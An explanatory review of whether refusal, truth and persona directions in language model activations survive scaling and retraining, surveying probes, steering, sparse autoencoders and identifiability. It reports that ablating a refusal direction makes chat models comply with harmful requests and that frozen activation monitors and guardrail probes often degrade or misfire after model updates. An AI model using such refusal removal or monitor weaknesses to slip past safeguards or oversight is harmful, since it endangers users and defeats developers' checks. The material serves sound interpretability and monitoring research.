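# Whether refusal, truth and persona directions persist as language models grow and are retrained

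## What are refusal, truth and persona directions, and how are they found?

A large language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to compute the next word. Some properties of the text, or of the model's upcoming reply, vary along particular directions in the space of these numbers. A refusal direction influences whether a chat model declines a request. A truth direction separates true statements from false ones, and a persona direction, or persona vector, corresponds to a character trait such as malice or sycophancy.

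Developers can use such signals to monitor a model, or alter them to change its behaviour. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its findings informed monitors, some more elaborate than a single direction, that now run in Google's public Gemini models. Monitors like these need little extra computation, because the model has already computed the numbers they use. But developers keep retraining and replacing models, and a monitor that uses a direction in today's model may not work on the next one. The evidence so far, from small open models, is that such a monitor often degrades when someone trains the model further, although the information it used usually survives and a new monitor can find it.

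### Activations, layers and training stages

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it passes a list of numbers, the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. An activation is the list at one layer for one token. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) uses small models whose lists range from 2,048 numbers (Qwen2.5-3B) to 4,096 (Llama-3.1-8B). Each activation is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers, and a direction is a line through that space.

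The choice of layer and token to read matters. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a suitable place in Meta's LLaMA-2-13B by running the model on two prompts. One ended with the true statement that Toronto is in Canada, and the other with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. They copied activations from the true run into the false run, one position and layer at a time, and recorded how far each change moved the model's answer towards "TRUE". One influential group of activations was over the end of the statement and its punctuation, and Marks and Tegmark took their truth directions from there.

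Training first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or a reasoning model, and anyone with access to the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can fine-tune it afterwards on a smaller set of examples. Each of these steps can change the activations that a monitor reads.

### Difference in means

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract the average activation over one set of examples from the average over another. Suppose a toy model's activations have two numbers, which average (2, 1) over a set of true statements and (0, 1) over a set of false ones. Subtracting the false average from the true one gives (2, 0), the difference-in-means direction. The second number, which might track topic or sentence length, cancels because its average is the same in both sets.

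To classify a new statement, researchers subtract the midpoint of the two averages, here (1, 1), from the statement's activation. They then project the result onto the direction, here (2, 0), by multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. A statement at (1.6, 3) leaves (0.6, 2), and 0.6 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 1.2. The result is positive, so the statement counts as true. A statement at (0.5, 3) gives −1 and counts as false.

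The arithmetic is the same with thousands of numbers, and the main choice is which two sets of text to contrast. For truth, Marks and Tegmark used templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", filled in correctly or incorrectly. For refusal, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) contrasted harmful with harmless instructions in 13 chat models. Persona vectors are also differences in means, and according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automatic procedure can extract one from a plain-language description of the trait.

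The subtraction picks up every average difference between the two sets, including unwanted ones. For example, true statements about cities tend to be probable text. For LLaMA-2-70B, Marks and Tegmark measured a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of a city statement and the probability the model gave it, so a "truth" direction found from those statements might only be a probability direction. They checked this with negated statements, where the correlation reverses (after "The city of Paris is not in", the model rates "France" as the most likely country), and with nonfactual text whose endings were either likely or unlikely. Probes trained on the likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on data where truth and probability diverge, so the model's activations contain some information about truth beyond plausibility. But because their statements were simple, they could not distinguish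 "true" from "commonly believed".

### Linear probes

A linear probe computes a score by multiplying each number in the activation by a weight, summing the products and adding a constant. The weights form the probe's direction, and training, usually by logistic regression, adjusts them until the score separates the labelled examples as well as possible.

The best linear classifier's direction can differ from the difference in means. Suppose the toy model's two numbers tend to rise and fall together within each set of statements, with a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.5. The averages have not changed, so the difference in means is still (2, 0), but the best linear classifier now weights the two numbers in the proportion 2 to −1. It subtracts half the second number from the first, which removes some of the variation in the first that is unrelated to truth. The weights are Σ⁻¹θ, where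 θ is the difference in means and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together within a set. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds this direction given unlimited data and the same covariance in both sets.

So a probe's weights and a difference in means are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the two respond differently to a change of coordinates. Doubling the scale of the toy model's first number turns the displacement (2, 0) into (4, 0), while a probe's weight on that number has to halve to give the same score. Anyone comparing directions across models has to know which kind each direction is.

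A monitor also needs a threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm. Kramár and colleagues used validation data to choose theirs, penalizing false alarms heavily. They also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, so a probe can fail even when the model hasn't changed.

### Steering, ablation and the difference between reading and causing

Steering adds a multiple of a vector to the activations while the model runs, so an activation h becomes h + αv, where v is the vector and α sets its strength. In the toy model, adding (2, 0) moves the average false statement from (0, 1) to (2, 1), the position of the average true one. If the model relies on that direction, it should now treat the false statement as true. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along a direction, to test whether the behaviour disappears. Arditi and colleagues found that ablating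 the refusal direction made chat models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

These interventions provide evidence about whether the model uses the information in its activations, while an accurate probe shows only that the information is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) calls these two claims "use" and "formation" respectively, and criticizes the literature for often conflating them.

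A direction can classify true and false statements accurately but have little effect on the model's output. Marks and Tegmark found directions using statements about cities, then used them to shift the model's activations on statements about Spanish vocabulary. They scored each shift from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones). In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-in-means direction scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction 0.13, although the two classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70B model the scores were 0.58 and 0.55, so the difference nearly disappeared. A direction can also classify truth poorly but have a large effect. In the 13B model, a difference-in-means direction found using text that was merely likely or unlikely scored 0.70, and they could not fully explain why. These models are old, but a probe's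 accuracy is not causal evidence in newer models either.

Steering one concept can also change others. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) illustrates this with three independent concepts represented in two dimensions. Their directions cannot all be at right angles, so pushing on one concept inevitably changes another. Steering with a probe's weights, a common shortcut, carries the same risk. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) attributes the side effects to confusing weights with displacements, and proposes a corrected way of adding the probe vector that disturbs other concepts less.

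### Sparse autoencoders

Difference in means and linear probes both start from a property that the researcher has chosen and labelled, while a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary, which usually has more items than the activation has numbers. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the number of items used at once. Each item, or latent, has its own direction.

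Researchers then name a latent by looking at which texts activate it, and they can steer with it as with any other vector. Lee and colleagues recount the best-known example, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Turning it up pushed the model's output towards the bridge. The name is a human interpretation, and it needs the same causal checks as a probe.

### The linear representation hypothesis

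All these methods lean on the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, noticed that people meant at least three things by it:

- Subspace: differences between matched pairs, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man", are parallel.
- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept.
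- Intervention: adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves unrelated ones alone.

They showed mathematically how the three connect and found supporting examples in LLaMA-2 7B. As Lee and colleagues note, the proofs cover only the final layer. In experiments, however, the clearest directions tend to be in the middle layers.

Lee and colleagues also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent all features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that isn't represented as a direction can be counted as an exception. They want researchers to state the model, layer, feature and dataset for each claim, and whether it concerns formation or use. On that view, finding a truth direction in one model doesn't guarantee that the next model has one, so the next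 model has to be tested separately.

The strong version has counterexamples. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped similar sparse autoencoder latents in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and found the days of the week arranged in order around a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, because projecting it onto any single line puts days from opposite arcs close together. Their definition of a multi-dimensional feature excludes pairs of independent features that happen to be side by side and pairs that are never active together. They then intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found that the models used them for calendar arithmetic. Researchers are still examining how to interpret the weekday circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tests whether activations that fall between two days reflect movement around the circle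 or just a shift that comes from the surrounding text.

Refusal, truth or a persona could still correspond to a single direction. But one vector may capture only part of the feature, and a researcher who looks only for single directions would then miss the rest.

### Three tests of persistence

"The direction persists" can mean three different things, and experiments test them separately.

- Re-derivation: run the same extraction procedure afresh on the new model.
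- Direct reuse: apply the old vector to the new model unchanged.
- Mapped transfer: learn a map between the two models' activations, and use it to convert the vector first.

If true statements in the toy example's next model average (1, 2) and false ones average (1, 0), re-deriving the direction gives (0, 2). Reusing (2, 0) directly fails because both averages now project to the same value. A map that swaps the two numbers turns (2, 0) into (0, 2) and makes the old monitor usable again. A researcher can learn such a map by running the same unlabelled texts through both models.

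Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, ran all three tests in one study. He trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for four monitoring tasks, froze the probes, and updated the models in twelve ways. He measured AUC, the chance that a random positive example outscores a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). After quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, about 2% of the frozen probes lost 0.05 or more of AUC. The share was 43% after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices, and 54% when he combined LoRA with quantization. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median 98% of the loss in the 42 cases he checked, and a map fitted without labels repaired all 111 cases that needed repair.

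Direct reuse often failed where re-derivation and mapped transfer succeeded. The damage also depended heavily on the task. Probes that detect personal information had large drops in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for a "refusal-compliance" probe. The 8% figure is weaker evidence about refusal than the name suggests, because the probe's labels marked whether a prompt was unsafe or only looked unsafe, not whether the model refused. The study is also a single-author preprint on two small models.

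AUC does not depend on the threshold, so a threshold can stop working even when AUC stays the same. If an update shifts every activation in the toy model by (0.5, 0), true statements outscore false ones exactly as often as before, but more false statements score above the old threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect across 16 public model updates, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In their 18 main comparisons, AUC changed by at most 0.0058, but the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts returned the rate to its target in all nine comparisons of their first phase, with no new labels.

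A direction can't always be reused directly in a separately trained model, because the two models' lists of activations can differ in length. Even when the lengths match, the axes need not correspond. Park and colleagues show that stretching or rotating a model's final-layer activations leaves its predictions exactly the same if the vectors for output words are adjusted to compensate, so training does not determine a single set of coordinates.

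Bakker and Louizos avoided this problem with a method similar to mapped transfer that needs no learned map. They described each text by the angles between its internal representation and those of a few hundred example texts, using the same examples in every model, and trained the probe on those angles. When applied unchanged to another model, these probes kept on average at least 85% of their above-chance performance, but the results varied widely. For picking the correct one of two answers, AUC fell only from 96.2% to 95.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but from 89.1% to 72.5% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions.

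## How can one tell whether two models share a direction?

Separately trained models can use different coordinates, so comparing their vectors number by number can show no match even when their directions correspond exactly. Researchers have to work out how one model's coordinates map onto the other's, then check that the resulting match is better than chance.

### The rotation problem

The toy model from the previous section, here called model A, has activations that average (2, 1) on true statements and (0, 1) on false ones, so its truth direction, scaled to length 1, is (1, 0). Model B is model A rotated by 90 degrees. Each activation (x, y) becomes (−y, x), and the weights are rotated to match, so B gives exactly the same answers as A. But B's averages are (−1, 2) and (−1, 0), so its truth direction is (0, 1).

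Researchers usually compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them. To calculate it, they multiply the directions' matching components, add the products and divide by both lengths. The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Here it is 0, although the two models are functionally identical.

We can find the rotation by running the same prompts through both models. Suppose one prompt produces (2, 1) in A and (−1, 2) in B, and another produces (1, 3) in A and (−3, 1) in B. The only matrix that maps both A activations to their B counterparts is the 90-degree rotation. It also maps A's truth direction, (1, 0), to B's, (0, 1). No rotation matches real models exactly, so researchers look for the best fit. The standard method, orthogonal Procrustes, finds the rotation R (reflections allowed) that minimises Σ‖Raᵢ − bᵢ‖², where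 aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' activations on prompt i, after subtracting each model's average.

Real transformers can also be rotated without changing their output, provided that every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream applies the rotation and every matrix that reads from it undoes the rotation. Many transformers divide the activation by its length before each block of computation, a step called RMSNorm, which still works because a rotation doesn't change the length. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running models at 4-bit precision, rotates models in this way after folding any per-coordinate scaling into the neighbouring weights. The same rotation must be used throughout the model, from the input embeddings to the output layer, as *ARO* (2026) notes.

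In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) measured the rotations between nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open model with 512-number activations, each trained from a different random seed. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's inner-layer activations less accurately than guessing the average activation would. After a Procrustes rotation, it reproduced 85% to 99% of the variance. The rotations looked like random draws. This is one independent researcher's work on a tiny model. About 98% of the dictionary directions also matched across copies at a cosine above 0.5 without any rotation, which is puzzling if the coordinates are randomly rotated.

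Coordinates are not completely arbitrary in practice. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, provisionally conclude that Adam, a common training algorithm, gives individual coordinates special significance. But there is still no reason to expect truth to end up in the same coordinate in two models, so researchers still have to align the two models' coordinates.

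### Shared starting weights and different widths

Fine-tuned models are easier to compare with their originals because they start from the same weights, and therefore the same coordinates, so one can directly measure the cosine between their directions. The cosine can still understate what the models share, because training can gradually rotate the coordinates. McCann compared an early checkpoint of one Pythia run (step 3,000) with the final one (step 143,000). The size of the best-fitting rotation implies an average cosine of about 0.72 between each axis and its earlier position, compared with roughly zero for separately trained copies. A dictionary from the early checkpoint failed on the final one until he applied the rotation. The two checkpoints span nearly all of pretraining, which is much longer than an ordinary fine-tune.

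Researchers can't directly compute the cosine between directions in models of different widths, because the two vectors have different numbers of entries. In a wider version of model A, with three numbers per activation, the truth direction might be (0, 0.6, 0.8), which can't be multiplied entry by entry with (1, 0). A rectangular matrix can convert one vector into the other. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that such a matrix can widen a transformer without changing its function if the matrix's columns are at right angles and have length 1. Two real models of different sizes aren't related this exactly, so researchers have to learn the map from prompts given to both models.

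Some studies score the overall similarity of two models' activations instead of using a map. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that several common scores rise with the ratio of activation width to number of prompts, even when the two sets of activations are unrelated. Wider models can therefore get higher scores without having more similar representations. The hypothesis is that models converge on a common representation as they grow. When Gröger and colleagues corrected the scores for chance, the convergence that earlier work had found with global measures largely disappeared, but agreement about which items are each other's nearest neighbours remained. A rising similarity score is thus weak evidence that larger models share a truth direction.

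### How large a cosine is more than chance?

In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. If we rotate the space so that one direction lies along the first axis, the cosine of the angle between them is the first coordinate of the other direction's unit vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√d. For d = 4,096 that is 0.016, so even a cosine of 0.05 would be unusual.

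That baseline assumes that directions are spread evenly through the space, but real activations are not. In several Qwen-family models, *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found an average cosine above 0.90 between the activations for unrelated questions. It corrected for this by subtracting a separate baseline for each model and layer, as *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) had done for older models. A difference in means already cancels any offset common to both sets of text. But the remaining variation is concentrated in relatively few directions, so two vectors can have a high cosine simply because both lie mostly within the space those directions span.

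Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured how much this matters in Qwen3-14B. They made a steering vector against sycophancy from 128 pairs of contrasting examples, then computed its cosine with three sets of 320 comparison directions:

| How they drew the comparison directions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Share with a cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly from the whole space | 0.014 | 0% |
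| From the eight dimensions with the most variation | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| From the same pairs, with labels swapped at random | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The second figure is close to 1/√8, or 0.354, the formula's value for an eight-dimensional space. The third is higher because swapping labels shrinks the average difference but often leaves it along roughly the same line, and rescaling the vector to length 1 undoes the shrinkage.

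A cosine of 0.3 between a refusal direction and its counterpart in an updated model would be more than 20 standard deviations from chance under the first baseline, but less than one under the second. These numbers come from one vector at one layer, so each comparison needs its own baselines.

### What linear identifiability guarantees

There is a theoretical reason to expect a linear map between models. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that if two models of a common type assign the same probabilities to every output, a single invertible matrix maps one model's final activations to the other's.

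The proof is short. A language model's last step gives token y, after text x, a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the final activation and g(y) is a learned vector for the token. Take the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens, a and b. The normalising constant cancels and leaves f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)). If a second model, with f′ and g′, has the same probabilities, then

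f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)) = f′(x)·(g′(a) − g′(b)).

Each pair of tokens gives one such equation. If the activation has M numbers, M suitable pairs give enough equations to solve for f′(x), which equals Af(x), with the same matrix A for every text. Any linear probe on one model then has an exact counterpart on the other. A difference in means v becomes Av, and a probe's weights w become (A⁻¹)ᵀw.

The existence of "suitable pairs" is an assumption called the diversity condition, which requires the differences between token vectors to span the whole space in both models. *All or None* (2024) gives an example that fails the condition, with three tokens whose vectors are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The activation's first number adds the same amount to all three scores, so it doesn't affect the probabilities and can vary freely from one model to another. Language models should meet the condition easily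 because they have far more tokens than dimensions (GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and activations of at most a few thousand numbers).

One gap that matters more in practice is that A need not be a rotation. A matrix that leaves (1, 0) unchanged and sends (0, 1) to (1, 1) is invertible, but it turns two perpendicular directions into directions 45 degrees apart. So even if the outputs matched perfectly, the angle between a refusal direction and a truth direction could differ between the two models.

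The theorem also covers only the last layer, while the clearest directions tend to be in the middle layers. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, measuring how well linear combinations of one model's activations correlate with linear combinations of another's. The last layers were much more alike across models than the earlier ones. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) proves an approximate version of the theorem for earlier layers, but that version depends on how much the later layers stretch or squeeze distances between activations.

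Most seriously, the theorem requires the two models to give exactly equal probabilities, and its conclusion can fail when they are only nearly equal. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) construct pairs of models that group their activations around differently arranged token vectors. As the token vectors get longer, both models become nearly certain of the same top answer, and the difference between their outputs shrinks towards zero. The activations do not change, and no linear map relates one model's activations to the other's. Nielsen and colleagues also found image classifiers with similar accuracy but quite different internal representations.

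Larger models may learn more similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues found this with wider networks in experiments on synthetic data. Roeder and colleagues found it in small image models as they raised the number of hidden units from 64 to 8,192. The representations they compared always had 64 numbers, so the width effect described by Gröger and colleagues can't explain the increase in similarity.

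However, the theorem's premise is false for the comparison that matters most here, between today's model and a much better successor, because a more capable model produces different outputs. A linear map may well work between them, but this needs to be tested.

### Counting shared latents

Another way to look for shared directions is to train a sparse autoencoder on each model and count the latents that match. However, two sparse autoencoders often learn different latents even when they are trained on the same model.

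In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. Each latent has two vectors, one that detects it in the activation and one that writes it back. For each kind of vector, they matched latents across the pair to maximise the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of latents were shared in Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 latents, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, with 131,000. The shared fraction fell as autoencoders got larger and rose with longer training. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of latents appeared in only one autoencoder, and many of those had clear interpretations.

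If 30% of two models' latents match, the models might differ a great deal or not at all, because two dictionaries trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds match at about the same rate. The match rate therefore means little without a same-model baseline from dictionaries with different seeds. Reusing a seed increases the number of matches. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had initialised every dictionary in its Gemma Scope collection with the same seed, and they think this probably explains why other researchers had found good matches between adjacent layers.

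The missing latents may matter less than one would expect from the percentages. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The unstable latents mostly responded to rare triggers such as word fragments, and removing them did little harm. As a group, the unstable latents also spanned much the same subspace in every run, so the autoencoders were dividing a shared subspace into different latents. A latent's failure to reappear is therefore poor evidence that the model has lost the underlying direction, and comparing subspaces is safer than comparing individual latents.

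Matching latents by their descriptions doesn't solve the problem either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which people looked for patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated a given direction in BERT, an early language model. They found a pattern for 80% of the model's own coordinates and for 82% of random directions.

### Controls for a claim of persistence

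Some controls are needed because a direction can change from layer to layer. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) tracked steering directions through four models of 28 to 34 layers. The cosine between a direction and its own version was about 0.5 two layers away and near chance eight layers away. One persona direction was an exception and kept a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 across 14 to 16 layers. Comparing mismatched layers can therefore make a direction seem absent from a model that has it at another layer. Layers should be matched by relative depth, since layer 24 is 86% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B but 71% of the way through Ministral-3-8B.

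Searching every pair of layers for the best match can make two models appear to share a direction when they don't. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the largest of 1,024 independent chance cosines in 4,096 dimensions would typically be about 0.05, three times the standard deviation of a single one. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the prompts, so that one model's activation for a prompt is paired with the other's for an unrelated prompt, and repeat the whole search. They then check whether the best match from the real pairing exceeds the best match from the shuffled ones.

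A learned map between two models and the direction being compared should both be tested on new prompts, preferably with different topics and wording. A linear map from 2,048 numbers to 4,096 has about 8.4 million entries. With 2,048 prompts or fewer, it can usually fit the training activations perfectly, even if the pairing of prompts between the models is shuffled, so its accuracy on those prompts is not evidence that the models share a direction.

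Random vectors give a baseline for behaviour as well as for cosines. Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B with their anti-sycophancy vector and with all 960 comparison directions, adjusting the strength so that each one changed the model's predictions on neutral prompts by the same amount. The real vector shifted the model's preference between two answers by 4.23 on average, more than any direction from the first two sets. Four of the 320 label-swapped vectors shifted it more, so the real vector failed the strict test the researchers had set in advance. But all four had cosines above 0.80 with the real vector, so they were nearly copies of it. For probes, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) suggests running the same analysis on a model with randomised weights to see whether the direction seems to appear there too.

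A behavioural test is necessary because a cosine can overstate or understate how similar two vectors' effects are. If the toy model's later layers ignore the second number, adding (1, 1) has the same effect as adding (1, 0), although their cosine is only 0.71. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) reports a more extreme case in Llama-3.1-8B, where two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 had nearly the same measured effect. I'd treat that result cautiously, since two vectors that both do very little would also look equivalent.

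The practical test for a refusal direction is to add or remove the converted vector in the new model, count how often the model refuses fresh requests, and compare the change in refusals with the change caused by equally disruptive random vectors.

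## Do chat models of all sizes have one refusal direction?

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, and found a direction that influences refusal in each one. Each model required a separate search, and later studies of similar models have found other directions that also influence refusal. A researcher can reasonably expect to find a refusal direction in a new chat model of this kind, but it may not be the only one.

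### The 13-model study

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* covers five families of open models from 2023 and 2024. The Qwen and Yi models learned to refuse by fine-tuning on example replies, while the Gemma and Llama models learned by preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the replies that raters prefer. The result therefore doesn't depend on one style of safety training.

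For each model, the researchers computed differences between the mean activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones. A chat model receives an instruction inside a template, whose last few tokens mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. The researchers read the activations at those tokens, when the model has processed the whole request but hasn't begun its reply. Each combination of layer and token gives one candidate direction, so Llama-3 8B, with 32 layers and five such tokens, has 160.

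They then used separate validation prompts to test each candidate's influence and picked one per model. The chosen direction had to make the model refuse harmless requests, and intervening on it had to leave the model's other output nearly unchanged. They also excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might represent only the opening words of a refusal, such as "I cannot".

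The location of the chosen direction varied a good deal:

| Model | Layer chosen (counting from 0) | Relative depth | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 15 of 24 | 63% | last |
| Qwen 7B | 17 of 32 | 53% | last |
| Qwen 14B | 23 of 40 | 58% | last |
| Qwen 72B | 62 of 80 | 78% | last |
| Yi 6B | 20 of 32 | 63% | fifth from last |
| Yi 34B | 37 of 60 | 62% | last |
| Gemma 2B | 10 of 18 | 56% | second from last |
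| Gemma 7B | 14 of 28 | 50% | last |
| Llama-2 7B | 14 of 32 | 44% | last |
| Llama-2 13B | 26 of 40 | 65% | last |
| Llama-2 70B | 21 of 80 | 26% | last |
| Llama-3 8B | 12 of 32 | 38% | fifth from last |
| Llama-3 70B | 25 of 80 | 31% | fifth from last |

A model's size doesn't predict the relative depth of its refusal direction. The largest Qwen model's direction is much deeper than those of the smaller Qwen models, while the largest Llama-2 model's is much shallower than those of its smaller relatives. The relative depth that worked for Llama-2 13B corresponds to layer 52 in Llama-2 70B, but the larger model's refusal direction is at layer 21.

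The researchers derived each of the 13 vectors separately, in its own model, and did not move any of them to another model. The study is good evidence that the method works across models, but it did not test whether a vector from one model works in another.

The vectors also differed in strength. As a quick measure, Arditi and colleagues added each vector while the model processed harmless requests and calculated the log-odds that its reply would begin like a refusal. The average was 7.7 for Llama-3 8B but only 0.13 for Llama-3 70B, which is close to even odds and barely above the cut-off of zero. Size alone can't explain the drop, because the average in the Qwen family was 1.6 at 1.8 billion parameters and 1.9 at 72 billion.

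The researchers called their paper an existence proof, said their extraction method was probably not the best, and warned that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

### Why one direction can be enough without being the only one

The experiments show that one direction is enough to influence refusal. Despite the word "single" in the paper's title, they can't rule out that other directions would work too, because the procedure was designed to pick just one from a list of candidates.

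Suppose a toy model's activations consist of two numbers, and it refuses whenever their sum is above 2. Harmless requests have activations of (0, 0) and harmful ones (1.5, 1.5). Adding either (3, 0) or (0, 3) to a harmless request's activations raises the sum to 3, so the model refuses. Setting either number to zero on a harmful request lowers the sum to 1.5, so the model doesn't refuse. Each direction passes both causal tests, although it carries only half of the signal. Every direction between them also passes both tests, including the difference in means, (1.5, 1.5).

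Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for such families of directions in real models. Instead of averaging activations, they used gradient descent to search for directions whose strength controls refusal and whose removal hardly affects answers to harmless requests. They then extended the search from one direction to a cone, which is the set of all vectors

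λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0,

where the b's are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The λ's can't be negative, because a negative amount of a refusal direction would push the model away from refusing. In the toy model, the cone is the quarter of the plane between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. To check that directions throughout each cone worked, not just those at its edges, they drew 256 random directions from it and tested each one separately. The weakest of these directions did worse as the number of dimensions rose. In the Qwen 2.5 family, from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, this decline was slower in the larger models. The researchers suggest that wider activations leave room for more separate refusal directions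 (the 14B model's activations have 5,120 numbers and the 1.5B model's have 1,536). If they are right, a single direction describes refusal less well as models grow.

However, a cone doesn't prove that a model has several refusal mechanisms. The toy model has a two-dimensional cone, but whether it refuses depends on a single sum. Perpendicular edges don't prove it either, because a change along one direction in an early layer can alter what later layers write along another. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one of two perpendicular refusal directions also weakened the other in later layers.

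They therefore set a stricter test, under which two directions are independent if removing either one leaves the cosine between the other and the model's activation unchanged at every layer. Several directions still passed, and each influenced refusal more than random vectors did, although the influence weakened with each direction they added. In Gemma 2 2B, intervening on several independent directions together had more effect than intervening on one. Combining difference-in-means vectors from several layers did not increase the effect, which suggests that those vectors all capture the same part of the mechanism.

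This is decent evidence for more than one route to refusal, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers generated the search's fixed target replies by steering with the difference-in-means direction, so the search may have kept finding variants of one mechanism. An optimiser can also find directions that affect a model's output but that the model never uses. To address this, the researchers showed that changing the prompt alone could alter the strength of one independent direction, but they didn't show it for the others.

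Cones also make models harder to compare, because two perpendicular directions in the same cone can both control refusal. If a researcher re-derives the refusal direction after an update and finds that it has low cosine similarity with the old one, the model may have reorganised its refusal mechanism, or the procedure may have found a different direction in an unchanged cone. Testing the old vector's effect on the updated model would help to distinguish these possibilities.

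Optimisation also picks a more precise refusal direction from the cone than difference in means does. Removing a refusal direction tends to lower a model's score on TruthfulQA, the misconceptions test, which suggests that the direction carries something besides refusal. For Gemma 2 9B, the score fell from 61.1 to 52.8 with the difference-in-means direction but only to 56.7 with the optimised one. On average, the optimised directions lowered the score by about 40% less.

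### Different kinds of refusal

Chat models may decline a request because it is dangerous, because it lacks necessary information, or because it asks for something the model can't do, such as describing its childhood. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference in means for each of 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen-7B-Chat.

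In Gemma, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Safety refusals formed one group, and refusals caused by missing information or abilities formed another.

The design would tend to produce a cosine of about 0.5 even if two kinds of refusal had nothing in common except that neither resembles the harmless set. Ten of the 11 directions are computed by subtracting the average activation for the same set of harmless prompts. If the averages for two kinds of refusal and for the harmless set are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the two difference vectors meet at 60 degrees and their cosine is exactly 0.5. We therefore can't determine from the cosines alone whether the 11 directions share a refusal component, and the steering experiments matter more.

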